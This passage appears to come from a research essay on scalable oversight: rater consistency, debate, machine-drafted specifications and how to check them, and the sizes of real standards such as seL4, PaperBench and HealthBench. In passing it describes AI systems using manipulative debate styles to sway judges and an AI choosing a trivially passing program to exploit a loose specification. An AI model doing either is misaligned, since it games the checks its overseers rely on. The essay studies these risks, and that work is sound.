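An overseer can avoid relying on an old sample by continuing to judge the system's current outputs. One could object that this only spreads the work over many judgements. Someone who makes 10,000 judgements may have supplied as much information as someone who wrote a long rule, and will have to make more next year.

Supporters of this view reply that the overseer has to judge only the cases that arise. A complete list of verdicts on texts of forty characters would take about 10^96 bits, but a company that judges 1,000 texts a day supplies at most 365,000 bits a year. The bank's directors can also put off their argument about loans of sizes 4 to 8 until somebody asks for one, when they will know who the customer is and what the money is for.

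I think the reply succeeds against the claim that an overseer must supply the whole predicate, but judging cases can still take a lot of work. Each yes-or-no judgement supplies one bit. The sorting rule takes 576 bits to write, so beyond 576 lists, writing the rule would have taken fewer bits than judging each list. If a standard takes a million bits to write, judging uses fewer bits for the first million cases. But each judgement may take much more work than writing one bit of the standard, because a judge might have to read a whole contract to decide between yes and no. And if a debate has to run 3,000 times to catch a lie, one case can require thousands of judgements.

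Judging case by case also works only if the overseer can recognise a bad case in time. Doctors could have examined every thalidomide prescription without seeing that the drug caused birth defects.

### How consistently people judge

The theorems can allow for some variation in people's answers, but recent studies differ on how much people's answers vary. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people rated AI-written responses almost identically, with an average correlation of 0.967 between pairs of raters. In *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (2026), experts scored conversations for skill in conflict resolution and project management. Even after several rounds of calibration, their agreement was 0.45 to 0.64, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

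Writing the standard down doesn't always help. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), graders who independently wrote criteria for the same business cases averaged 10.7 criteria each, and any two graders differed by 3.6 criteria on average. *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026) tested whether an outsider could apply a finished rubric. The outsider's agreement with another annotator ranged from 0.92 for images of a traditional board game to 0.64 for images of a guide cane, partly because the rubric's designers knew things they hadn't written down.

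People also disagree with themselves. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were, and when they rated them again after a long delay, they gave exactly the same overall rating in 16 of 24 cases. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten people repeat 75 comparisons after three days. They preferred the same response 68 per cent of the time, and were least consistent when they had first called one response only "slightly better".

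Suppose each judgement has an 80 per cent chance of matching the person's settled preference, independently of the others. Two judgements of the same case then agree 68 per cent of the time, because 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. By Shannon's formula for a noisy channel, each judgement carries at most about 0.28 bits, so identifying one of 2^100 predicates takes at least about 360 judgements instead of 100. That is a modest increase, and asking several people would reduce the noise.

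The calculation assumes a settled preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) looked at cases in which the same person scored identical AI responses very differently, such as 87 and 54, or 47 and 1. It attributed only one of these cases to instability in a genuine preference. Its other categories include having no real opinion and forming one only because somebody asked. In such cases, there may be no intended predicate for the judgements to reveal.

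Asking more people also doesn't help if they all make the same mistake. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people each judge an AI debate about a detective story. In some debates, one side used a manipulative style, such as extra length, jargon or fallacies. This moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether or not it was accusing the real culprit. The study was too small to establish an effect for any single style. It also used only debates in which the style had already swayed at least one AI judge, so the effect might be smaller in an average debate. But training a system to win debates would also select for styles that sway its judges.

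Debate may still be better than the alternatives. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), earlier experiments found that judges were more accurate when two systems argued than when they questioned a single system that had been assigned the wrong answer half the time. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four oversight games. Debate had the highest success rate, but every method did worse as the overseen system became stronger. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reanalysed earlier work in which simple oversight methods seemed to succeed. They found that the human evaluators probably did well partly because they knew things the AI systems didn't, an advantage that shrinks as the systems improve.

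## The view that machines can draft the standard and the overseer approve it

An overseer who judges individual cases must judge each new one, but a written rule needs approval only once, at least in principle. Writing the rule is the hard part, so some researchers propose leaving that to AI systems. A system turns the overseer's request into a specification, the overseer checks the specification, and the verifier uses it to check the work. If checking is easier than producing, this saves the overseer effort on both the work and the standard.

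Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, makes this case for software. Programmers increasingly accept AI-written code without reading it, so he wants AI systems to write checkable statements of what the code should do. For example, the request "given a list of integers, remove duplicates" is ambiguous. Given [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], the program could return [1, 2, 3, 4], keeping one copy of each number, or [1, 3, 4], dropping every number that occurs more than once. Someone who couldn't write a formal specification can still say which result they wanted.

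The overseer is then like the Queen choosing a stamp from finished drawings. Choosing between the two readings supplies one bit, and the machine supplies the rest of the specification. This works only if the machine already has a lot of information about what the overseer wants. An overseer who could only approve or reject random 576-bit strings would have to look at about 10^173 of them to find the sorting rule.

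### Translating a request or generating tests for it

One form of the proposal is autoformalisation, the automatic translation of plain language into formal logic. A translator often has to decide things that the original leaves open. Abeywickrama, Bennaceur and colleagues (2022), in *On Specifying for Trustworthiness*, cite Rule 163 of the UK's Highway Code, which tells overtaking drivers to return to the left as soon as possible without cutting in. A version for machines might have to state how many metres count as cutting in at each speed. The rule doesn't contain those numbers, so the overseer has to check them against something else. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (2025) argues more generally that a request is unlikely to reveal where a specification departs from the user's intent. The specification should already include anything the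 request described.

A machine can also draft tests, which are examples of inputs with the right outputs. TiCoder, a system that Lahiri helped develop, writes several candidate programs and looks for inputs that make their outputs differ. Given the request "Find the shared elements from two lists", it asks the user whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should produce [2, 2]. If the user says no, TiCoder discards the programs that keep repeated items.

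For work that isn't code, a machine can suggest grading criteria. Shankar and Zamfirescu-Pereira (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, built a tool that does this for language model outputs. They noticed "criteria drift", in which people need criteria to grade outputs, but grading outputs helps them work out their criteria. Some criteria seemed to depend on the outputs people had seen. Overseers who approve a list of criteria before seeing any work may therefore want a different list afterwards.

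### Inferring the goal

A machine can try to infer the goal from people's behaviour instead of translating a request. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes this as a game between a human and a robot. Both try to maximise the same reward, a score for how good the results are, but only the human knows how to calculate it.

In their example, the human and the robot make paperclips and staples. Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple 1 − θ, where θ is a number between 0 and 1 that only the human knows. The human goes first and makes two items in any combination. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

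Suppose θ is 0.49, so staples are worth slightly more. A human who ignores the robot will make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1. A robot that expects this, and initially considers all values of θ equally likely, learns only that θ is below 0.5. Its average estimate of θ is then 0.25, so it makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the human instead makes one of each, the robot concludes that the two are worth about the same and makes 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each therefore loses 0.02 on the human's own items but gains 4.1 on the robot's.

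Making two staples and then 90 more is worth 92(1 − θ), while making one of each and then 50 of each is worth 51. These are equal when θ is 41/92. The same comparison for paperclips gives 51/92, so the human should make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 to 0.55. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that a human who wants to be understood should teach, which can mean doing the task slightly worse.

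The human has three possible moves, so a move supplies at most 1.58 bits. That is enough here because the robot already knows that only paperclips and staples matter, how to combine their values, and that the human is choosing sensibly. Without this last assumption, a human who makes two staples might prefer staples, or might prefer paperclips and choose badly. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, relax the assumption that the human is rational, but the robot still needs some model of how people's choices relate to what they want. Looking for the simplest explanation isn't enough, according to *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017).

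A machine can also infer the goal from an imperfect written reward. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) imagine an engineer who writes a reward for a robot that should reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. The engineer considers only lawns and dirt paths, but the robot later comes across lava. The reward doesn't penalise lava, so a robot that follows it literally may drive straight through.

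Their method treats the written reward as evidence of what Alice wants. It assumes that

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × E)

where E is the score, under the true reward, that the robot could expect if it followed the written reward on the maps Alice had in mind. The number β represents how good she is at writing rewards. Those maps contain no lava, so E is the same whether or not the true reward penalises lava. What Alice wrote is equally good evidence for both possibilities.

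Suppose a route across the lava scores 10 if lava is harmless and −100 if it isn't, while a detour scores 8 either way. A robot that considers both possibilities and plans for the worse one takes the detour. In simulations, robots that planned like this avoided lava more often than robots that maximized the reward as written. They did worse when they relied on a classifier that had categories only for the familiar kinds of ground.

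The same caution would make the robot avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that robots will need to ask the designer further questions. The method also can't be expected to work well if none of the rewards it considers is close to the true one. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) reduces the designer's work by letting them write a separate reward for each environment and having the machine combine the rewards. In each case the overseer doesn't have to state a complete standard, but the machine still has to get its evidence from the overseer.

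### Where the checking ends

Approving a specification means checking it against a standard, the intended predicate, which nobody has written down. If somebody writes it down, the overseer has to check that document too. This is why Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, write that having a machine draft the specification "only relocates the trust problem".

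A proof can't end this regress. It can show that two formal statements agree, but the overseer's intention isn't a formal statement. In *IronSpec*, Goldweber, Yu and colleagues say that specifications by their nature can't be proven correct, and propose testing them as programmers test software. *Testing Specifications In Dafny*, which introduces the same work, calls such testing a compromise.

The regress ends when a person can tell from a result whether it is what they wanted, without consulting another document. When the task is to find the elements two lists share, it ends almost immediately, because most people can see that 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 4 share 2 and 3. For economic policy, it may not reach a useful end if nobody can recognise a good result.

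Drafting therefore relies on the overseer's ability to judge cases, but it requires fewer judgments, because the overseer can pick one draft out of many by answering a few well-chosen questions. The answers don't show that any of the drafts is right.

It would help if each level of checking were easier than the one before. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested whether it is, using 32 people and multiple-choice questions. Some people answered the questions, others judged pairs of answers, and others judged pairs of those judgements. On school mathematics questions, accuracy rose from 66 per cent to 83, then 91, and 94 at a further level, while the time per question stayed at about 15 minutes. Part of the gain came from putting more people's work into each question, since a majority vote among the original answers, with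 the same total effort as the highest level, reached 86 per cent.

The pattern was weaker when people checked AI systems on harder questions. With the larger of two AI models, people got 44 per cent of the mathematics questions right on their own, 69 per cent when judging the AI's answers and 70 per cent when judging its critiques. Accuracy fell to 66 per cent at the next level, and it also fell at that level with the smaller model. All these questions had an answer key, so the experiment shows that extra levels can help people apply a standard, but it didn't test whether they help people decide what the standard should be.

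### Checking a specification with a fault in it

There are several ways to check a draft without reading it line by line. A specification that Lahiri discusses shows how they work. The language model GPT-4 wrote it for a program that returns the common elements of two lists, with two conditions:

- every item in the result appears in both lists
- no item appears twice in the result

Expert reviewers had rated this specification "strong", but an empty result meets both conditions whatever the two input lists contain. The corrected version also requires the result to include every item that appears in both lists. These are the verdicts for the lists [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4].

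| Proposed result | Faulty draft | Corrected draft |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 3 | accept | accept |
| 3, 2 | accept | accept |
| 2 | accept | reject |
| 3 | accept | reject |
| empty list | accept | reject |
| 2, 2, 3 | reject | reject |
| 1, 2, 3 | reject | reject |

If a machine has produced two drafts of the standard, a program can search for a result that one accepts and the other rejects, such as the empty list. The program then shows this result to the overseer, who can say that it is unacceptable in this case without knowing any logic. That answer rules out the faulty draft.

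Having machines draft the standard fails when the drafts share a mistake. Dai and colleagues had a model write 30 specifications for a program that finds the last position where a list of numbers goes down, or returns −1 if it never does. Eight specifications made the same mistake of always allowing −1, and only five were correct, so a vote would have chosen a faulty specification. A program that wrongly returned −1 for the list 6, 0, 1, 2, 3 would then pass the check.

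Dai and colleagues try to prevent shared mistakes by having the model write each specification in two artificial languages with different building blocks. They accept the specification only if a program can prove that the two versions mean the same thing. On two sets of programming tasks, the accepted specifications that allowed the correct outputs rejected 98.6 and 96.2 per cent of buggy programs, compared with 92.8 and 78.3 per cent for the best alternative. Agreement is also weak evidence of correctness if one system copies another. In *When Verification Is Not Agreement* (2026), one AI agent writes a rule and another writes a program to match it, and an audit removes cases in which the program simply calls the rule.

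Another method is to translate the draft back into plain language. The faulty draft might become "The result contains only items that are in both lists, without repeats." Some readers will notice that the sentence has "only" but not "all". Reading formal statements seems to be easier than writing them. In *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), people trained in formal methods made many mistakes when translating English into temporal logic but tended to do well in the other direction. However, a machine that infers the intended meaning may translate the draft as "the items that both lists share", which hides the fault.

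The overseer can also list consequences that ought to follow from the draft. For example, if both lists are 1, 2, 3, the result should contain all three numbers. A program that tries to prove this from the faulty draft will fail, and can offer the empty list as a counterexample. A consequence that follows from both drafts, such as "Swapping the two lists should make no difference", wouldn't reveal the fault.

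A tool can detect some faults without any information about what the overseer wants. The first condition applies to every item in the result, so an empty result meets it trivially. Engineers call this vacuity. *LASA* (2025) gives the example of "every request is eventually followed by a grant", which holds in any system where nobody makes a request. A tool can test the common-elements draft with a program that always returns an empty list, and report that the program passes. The overseer still has to decide whether that is a fault, because an empty list may be the right answer to "list any errors in this document". *Bounded Loops* (2026) says that such checks are standard in commercial model checkers, which compare a system with a formal specification, but that nothing equivalent exists for the hand-written tests people mostly use on AI agents' work.

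Finally, the overseer can test the draft with deliberately wrong programs. The faulty draft accepts a program that stops after the first shared item and so returns just 2. *User Experience with Language-Independent Formal Verification* (2019) reports that the prover failed to verify any of 32 deliberately faulty versions of a program. *MutDafny* (2025) uses altered programs to find weak specifications automatically. It also reports that IronSpec, which alters the specification instead, found two faults in specifications for 14 Dafny methods.

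Testing a specification against wrong programs can only show that it is too loose. To find out whether it is too strict, the overseer needs right answers that the specification might reject. In both cases, somebody has to know which answers are right. For example, a program that returns 2, 2 for the lists 1, 2, 2 and 2, 2, 3 is wrong only because the user doesn't want repeats.

These checks may all miss that both drafts accept 3, 2. If the overseer wants the items in their original order, both drafts make the same mistake, so comparing them won't reveal it. The mistake shows up only if somebody includes a reordered result among the tests.

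### Drafting and authorising

These checks work no matter who wrote the draft, so the overseer can delegate the drafting to one or more machines. Authorising a draft is a separate step that makes it the standard in force, and the earlier arguments are reasons for people to keep that step even when a machine can correctly identify what they want.

It isn't always clear what the overseer has authorised. If the bank's directors have agreed that the rule will be an upper limit, their answers to 11 questions about loan sizes determine that limit. But the program that drafts the rule might add an exception for shipping companies because it predicts that the directors would want one. It might also correct the draft after the vote. The directors haven't approved either change, even if it improves the rule.

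Auditors could also run the tests for the directors and report the results before the vote. The directors would then rely on the auditors to know which results are wrong.

### What a reader can't see in a draft

Approval can become a formality if the overseer can't see what a draft leaves out. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) reports a study in which 62 people judged whether specifications for robots playing capture the flag guaranteed that the blue team would win. They chose the right one of three answers 45 per cent of the time. They were usually right about valid specifications, but usually wrong about ones that allowed blue to lose. Translating the formulas into English didn't significantly improve their accuracy. People familiar with formal methods scored higher, but were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

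The participants were judging someone else's specifications for an unfamiliar game, so overseers may do better with standards for their own work. But a tendency to approve makes an overseer's approval much less informative. Suppose 80 per cent of drafts are right, and an overseer approves 90 per cent of the right ones and 60 per cent of the wrong ones. Then 14 per cent of the approved drafts are wrong, compared with 20 per cent of all drafts. If the overseer approved right and wrong drafts equally often, 20 per cent of the approved drafts would be wrong too.

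One reply is that overseers shouldn't have to approve a draft just by reading it. Siu and colleagues suggest showing people several specifications to choose from, along with examples of what each would allow, though they didn't test this. Lahiri reports a study of 15 professional developers, who judged AI-written code correctly 84 per cent of the time with TiCoder, a tool that asks about examples, and 40 per cent of the time without it. The tasks were short programming problems, for which people can usually recognise the right output.

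Examples help only if someone or something comes up with the right ones. Alice could have approved any number of drafts about grass and dirt without anyone asking her about lava. The question would come up only when the robot reached lava, and only if its designers had built it to detect that her instructions didn't cover it.

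## How large specifications turn out to be

The time an overseer needs to understand a standard depends partly on the standard's length. Yudkowsky expected a safe wish to be as long as a whole human morality, while Ashby thought that what people want is often simple. People have already written standards for operating systems, theorems, medical advice and research, so anyone can count their lines or criteria. These counts mean little unless we also know how much each standard relies on definitions elsewhere and how many pieces of work it covers.

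### An operating-system kernel

seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls which programs get to use the processor and the memory. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, proved that its C code does only what its specification allows. The specification has 4,900 lines. The program has 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly, which consists of direct instructions to the processor, and the hand-written proof has about 165,000. By this count the specification is a little over half as long as the C code. Klein and colleagues make it one third, because the C program grows to 15,000 lines in the logical notation they used for the specification.

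The specification is short partly because it leaves some choices open. A kernel has to decide which program runs next, and the specification needs only a few lines to let it choose any program that is ready, or none. A more detailed 13,000-line version, which Klein and colleagues used as a step in the proof, describes how the kernel searches its queues by priority. A kernel that always chose to run nothing would satisfy this part of the short version, and an AI system looking for the easiest program to prove correct might build one, although no engineer would.

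Writing the specification took about four person-months, compared with 2.2 person-years for designing and programming the kernel and 11 for the proof. The four months don't include later revisions, and the first stage of the proof led to some 300 changes in the specification.

In *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (2025), Gernot Heiser, one of the kernel's designers, compares it with five other verified systems, two of which he doesn't name. The sizes below are in thousands of lines.

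| System | Specification | Code | Proof | Specification ÷ code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | 4.9 | 8.5 | 165 | 0.58 |
| CertiKOS | 1.4 | 6.5 | 95 | 0.22 |
| SeKVM | 1.7 | 3.8 | 24 | 0.45 |
| Ironclad | 3.5 | 7.0 | 33 | 0.50 |
| Unnamed, smaller | 0.6 | 0.5 | 5 | 1.20 |
| Unnamed, larger | 2.3 | 4.6 | 11 | 0.50 |

Heiser's main point is that proof sizes mean little unless one knows how complete each specification is. His example is also a sorting program. Completing its specification makes the proof longer too, while the code stays the same. He doesn't try to formalise the condition about repeated numbers, because he is sure he would get it wrong. The same caution applies to the last column of the table. CertiKOS may have a short specification because the system does less, or because the specification includes fewer requirements for what it does.

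The 4,900 lines also describe a kernel on a machine that behaves as expected. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what this involves:

- about 340 lines of assembly are correct
- 1,200 lines of boot code start the kernel in the right state
- the processor works as the model predicts, including its caches and its translation of memory addresses
- other devices with direct access to memory don't overwrite the kernel
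- for the proof that secrets don't leak, the model includes every channel through which they could

The project says that the last assumption is false, because the proof doesn't cover leaks through timing. The others are short to state but assume a great deal, since "the processor works" is a claim about every instruction the kernel uses. *Granite* (2026) describes a proof for a different processor that replaces an assumption of this kind with a specification of about 700 lines. Users still have to trust a model of the memory and another of the outside world.

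The seL4 project reports no functional defects in its verified code in more than 15 years, but it has found small defects in every class of code that the proof assumes is correct.

### A compiler

A compiler translates the programs people write into instructions for a processor. CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof of correctness, and its specification fits in one sentence: if the source program does nothing that C leaves undefined, the compiled program must have the same observable behaviour.

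That sentence depends on the meaning of every construct in C and every processor instruction the compiler uses, and somebody had to write those meanings out. In 2009, CompCert consisted of about 42,000 lines of formal text. About 4,200 defined the languages involved, 5,900 contained the compiler, and 32,000 contained the proof. The definition of the source language, a large part of C, took 1,100 lines. The overseer can ignore the definitions of languages that the compiler uses only between translation steps, because the final theorem is only about the first and last languages. But each kind of processor needs its own definition, and CompCert (2025) now supports four families of processors.

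Monniaux and Boulmé (2022), in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, list what else users have to trust, including the proof checker, the software that turns the formal text into a runnable compiler, and the tools that assemble and link its output. CompCert's model of the machine is also simpler than a real machine. It represents a memory address as a block and a position within it, while a real processor uses a single number, and some of the code that bridges this difference has no proof. Engineers who use CompCert for nuclear safety equipment strictly avoid the extensions that the proof doesn't cover, according to *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (2026).

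The seL4 specification covers one kernel, whereas the same CompCert specification covers every program the compiler translates, however many there are. But CompCert's specification only requires the compiled program to match its source. If the source deletes a customer's records by mistake, a correct compiler preserves the mistake, so the programmer still needs a separate standard for the source.

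### Theorems and the definitions behind them

The difference in length between the standard and the work is greatest in mathematics. The four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions share a colour. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the seL4 proof, puts the machine-checked proof of this theorem at about 60,000 lines in *Proof Statistics*.

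The formal statement of the four colour theorem takes only a few lines, but it depends on careful definitions of "map", "region" and "neighbouring". If regions that meet at a single point counted as neighbours, a pie cut into five slices would need five colours, and the theorem would be false.

Mathematicians keep such definitions in shared libraries. Mathlib, the main library for the proof assistant Lean, has well over a million lines, but most of them are theorems and proofs. Any one statement needs only a small part of the library, though that part can still be large. In 2020, Kevin Buzzard, Johan Commelin and Patrick Massot published a formal definition of perfectoid spaces, which are objects from modern number theory. They had to formalise a good deal of topology and algebra before anybody could state a theorem about these spaces in Lean. Even a one-line theorem about them depends on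 all of that work, but later theorems reuse it, so the work of definition per theorem falls as mathematicians prove more.

Longer statements also tend to need much longer proofs. *Empirical Study Towards a Leading Indicator for Cost of Formal Software Verification* (Matichuk, Murray and colleagues, 2015) found that proof size grows with the square of statement size. Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Measurement and Estimation* gives the sample as 15,018 lemmas from the seL4 proof and a public archive. If the pattern holds, doubling a statement's length roughly quadruples the length of its proof, so checking proofs by machine saves the overseer a larger share of the reading as the work grows. This is only a tendency, since the four-colour theorem has a short statement and a very long proof.

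### Criteria for open-ended work

Nobody has a formal definition of good medical advice, so people often grade work like this with a rubric, a list of criteria that a judge marks one at a time. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) uses rubrics to test whether AI agents can replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) grades answers in 5,000 health conversations, and *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that physicians from 60 countries helped develop it. *ClinConsensus* (2026) gives the figures for HealthBench and introduces a larger set of criteria for Chinese clinical cases.

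| Set | Criteria | Tasks | Criteria per task | Who wrote them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaperBench | 8,316 | 20 | 416 | OpenAI engineers with one author of each paper |
| HealthBench | 48,562 | 5,000 | about 10 | 262 physicians |
| ClinConsensus | 75,000 | 2,500 | 30 | physicians |

The averages partly reflect the designers' choices. ClinConsensus has exactly 30 criteria for every case, however complicated. The PaperBench rubrics range from 69 criteria to 1,963, with a median of 192. Starace and colleagues say that many other versions of their rubrics would be no less valid. They kept dividing each requirement until an expert could check each part in less than 15 minutes, and they note that a more reliable judge would need less detail.

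Most of the PaperBench criteria aren't needed to define success. Only 566, about 28 per paper, test whether the agent's results match the paper's. Starace and colleagues point out that a rubric could consist of these alone, since replication means matching the results. The other 93 per cent test whether the agent wrote and ran the right code, mainly so that it can earn partial credit. In the longest rubric, 1,815 of the 1,963 criteria test whether parts of the code ran, and 22 test the results. An overseer who only wants to accept complete replications could therefore use a much shorter standard.

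The agents never see the rubric. They work out what to replicate from the paper and some clarifications by its authors, so these sources must already contain most of what the rubric requires. Even so, each rubric took many tens of hours to write. Two engineers drafted it, and one of the paper's authors then corrected it, often over several rounds. An expert needs at least several days to replicate one of these papers, so writing the rubric may have taken about as long as replicating the paper once. The effort was worthwhile because OpenAI could reuse each rubric. It ran 646 attempts, an average of about 32 per paper.

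### How often people can reuse a criterion

A criterion that applies to many tasks has to be written only once. HealthBench has 34 such criteria. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) counts 8,053 uses of them, about 237 each, and 49,184 uses of criteria that physicians wrote for a particular conversation. The shared criteria therefore account for 14 per cent of all uses. Without reuse, HealthBench would have needed about 57,200 criteria instead of 48,562, so reuse shortens the list by only about 15 per cent.

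This count misses criteria that express the same idea in different words. *Health-SCORE* (2026) uses a language model to group the criteria for one of HealthBench's seven themes by meaning, then writes one general criterion for each group, for a total of 29. For example, criteria about keeping a patient's details accurate and not inventing laboratory results both fall under a general rule against unsupported claims.

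This is a large reduction, but the general rule is short partly because it leaves more to the judge, who has to work out which claims to check. The original criterion pointed to the laboratory results. Physicians don't always agree on how to apply general criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) looks at 29,511 cases in which at least two physicians applied one of the 34 shared criteria to the same answer, and finds that they disagreed in 22.5 per cent. The rate was 30 per cent for criteria about asking for missing information and 19 per cent for criteria about expressing uncertainty. The data don't include the criteria written for single conversations, which may be no clearer.

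A rubric can also reuse standards that other people have already written. *Position* (2026) uses a language model and manual checks to examine 1,135 criteria in a related set called HealthBench Professional. Of the 985 criteria about clinical matters, 881, or 89 per cent, are supported by a passage in an existing medical guideline. The rubric's writers still had to choose which passages mattered for each conversation, but other doctors had already decided what good treatment was. The relevant guideline can't have supplied the standard for another 67 criteria, which deal with points it doesn't mention, or for the 28 that contradict it.

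### Documents that cover everything a model does

OpenAI and Anthropic have each written a plain-language document on how their models should behave. OpenAI's Model Spec was about ten pages long when it first appeared in May 2024, and a rewritten version in February 2025 had about sixty. The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 has roughly 23,000 words, compared with about 2,700 in the 2023 version. Some of the added text explains the reasons behind the rules, so the standard itself may not be eight or nine times as demanding.

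Both documents are short for what they cover. Even if each HealthBench criterion were only ten words long, together the criteria would be about 21 times as long as the constitution, although health is only one of many subjects people ask Claude about.

The Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution can be this short because they leave most judgements to the reader. The Model Spec separates rules that nobody can override from defaults that developers or users can change, and illustrates many of them with examples of better and worse answers. The constitution has a short list of absolute prohibitions, such as helping to make weapons that could cause mass casualties. On most other matters it describes values and considerations for the model to weigh, and Anthropic says it generally prefers good judgement to strict rules.

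Abeywickrama and colleagues point out that driving instructors spend much of their time on special cases that the Highway Code doesn't settle, and that much of the driving test checks whether learners interpret the rules alike. The Code's length therefore leaves out much of what a driver learns, just as a constitution's length leaves out what the model learned in training, including how it interprets words such as "harm".

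### Whether the standard grows with the work

Lines, criteria and words are hard to compare, so the table below roughly converts them into bits. It assumes 40 characters to a line, 150 to a criterion and 6 to a word, at 8 bits per character.

| Standard | What it covers | Rough size |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting rule | lists of any length | 576 bits |
| Average PaperBench rubric | replicating one paper | 500,000 bits |
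| Anthropic's constitution | everything a model does | 1.1 million bits |
| seL4 specification | one kernel | 1.6 million bits |
| HealthBench criteria | 5,000 conversations | 58 million bits |

All of these are far below the 10^96 bits that an arbitrary rule about forty characters of text would need, and ordinary file compression would make each of them smaller still. So people can write standards for complicated work. The standards differ more importantly in how much people have to add to them when there is more work to check.

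Compiling a thousand more programs requires no addition to a compiler's specification. Proving a thousand more theorems may require some new definitions, but the proofs can reuse most of the old ones. Adding a thousand papers to PaperBench would require about 416,000 more criteria at its current average. If each paper's rubric took 50 hours to write, the rubrics would take about 25 person-years, as much as the design, programming and proof of seL4 together. The standard stays manageable when settled definitions carry over from one task to the next, but it grows roughly in proportion to the number of tasks when experts write criteria for each one. A general document avoids that growth by relying on a reader who already knows most of what it leaves out.

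The growth in the rubrics may be partly avoidable. Their designers wanted criteria that a judge could apply easily, and had little reason to look for the shortest set of rules that would give the same verdicts. Every size in the table is therefore an upper limit on the length of the shortest standard with the same content. If someone showed that judges reached the same verdicts with 29 general criteria as with thousands of specific ones, that would be good evidence that the intended predicate is short, at least for judges with that much medical knowledge.

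The figures also come from work that somebody was able to specify. Klein and colleagues designed their kernel to be easier to verify. Starace and colleagues left out papers that were purely theoretical, needed new human data or didn't contain enough detail to replicate, and they needed an author willing to help with each rubric. Abeywickrama and colleagues say that expertise in medical diagnosis has historically not been written down explicitly, which makes it hard even to list what a good system should do. We can't measure the length of a standard that nobody has managed to write, and it could be much longer than any of these.

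## What happens when the written standard is wrong

Even a long standard can be wrong. A mistake in it creates a specification gap, which can let bad work pass (a wrong acceptance) or make good work fail (a wrong rejection). People who trust checking expect these gaps to be small and expect to find them in time, while people who doubt it expect AI systems to find them first. So far, the evidence favours the first group on wrong rejections and the second on wrong acceptances.

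### Wrong rejections

On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 ran off the end of the runway at Warsaw. Two of the 70 people on board died, according to Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Airbus A320-211 D-AIPN, Tuesday 14 September 1993*. An A320 slows after landing using spoilers, which are panels on the wings that press the aircraft onto its wheels, and thrust reversers, which redirect the engines' thrust forwards. Using them at the wrong moment in flight could be fatal, so the designers kept them locked until the aircraft was on the ground. Their rule for "on the ground" depended on whether the aircraft's weight had compressed the shock absorbers in its landing gear.

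According to the official accident report, which the University of Bielefeld hosts online, the right leg of the landing gear touched down 770 metres along the runway, and the left leg nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres. The pilot tried the wheel brakes after the first contact, and when they didn't work he asked the other pilot to help. The aircraft continued at about 160 knots until the left leg came down, and only then did the spoilers and reversers unlock. The aircraft had also come in about 20 knots faster than recommended for its weight, so the rule wasn't the only cause.

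The designers wanted the aircraft to be able to brake whenever it was on the runway, but the rule they wrote didn't cover a landing on one leg. The pilots noticed within seconds, but by then nobody could change the rule. A standard that is too strict is safe only if doing nothing is safe. Rejecting an AI system's work is usually safe, but at Warsaw a wrong rejection left a fast-moving aircraft on the runway without two of its means of stopping.

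When a test of an AI system rejects a correct answer, the worst result is usually an inaccurate score. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) is about a set of 500 programming problems that AI companies used to compare their models. Each problem comes from a real report of a fault or missing feature in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the report and the code, but not the tests that will check its fix, which the project's programmers wrote for their own fix. The benchmark's designers wanted to accept any fix that solves the reported problem, but under the specification, only fixes that pass these tests count as correct.

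In one problem, the task is to make a diagram tool read type hints, notes in a program about what kind of data it handles. The original fix happened to add a function called `get_annotation`, and the tests import it by name, so a working fix that gives its function another name fails. In another problem, the task description mentions one fault in a mathematical function, but the tests cover three.

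OpenAI audited 138 problems that its model o3 hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each one. It found serious faults in at least 82 of them (59.4 per cent). In 49 of these, the tests required details of the original fix that the problem description didn't mention. In 26, the tests checked for functions that the description didn't ask for, and the other seven had various faults. The audit covered the hardest problems, so the rate for the whole set is probably lower. But even if the other 362 problems are all sound, the overall rate is at least 16 per cent.

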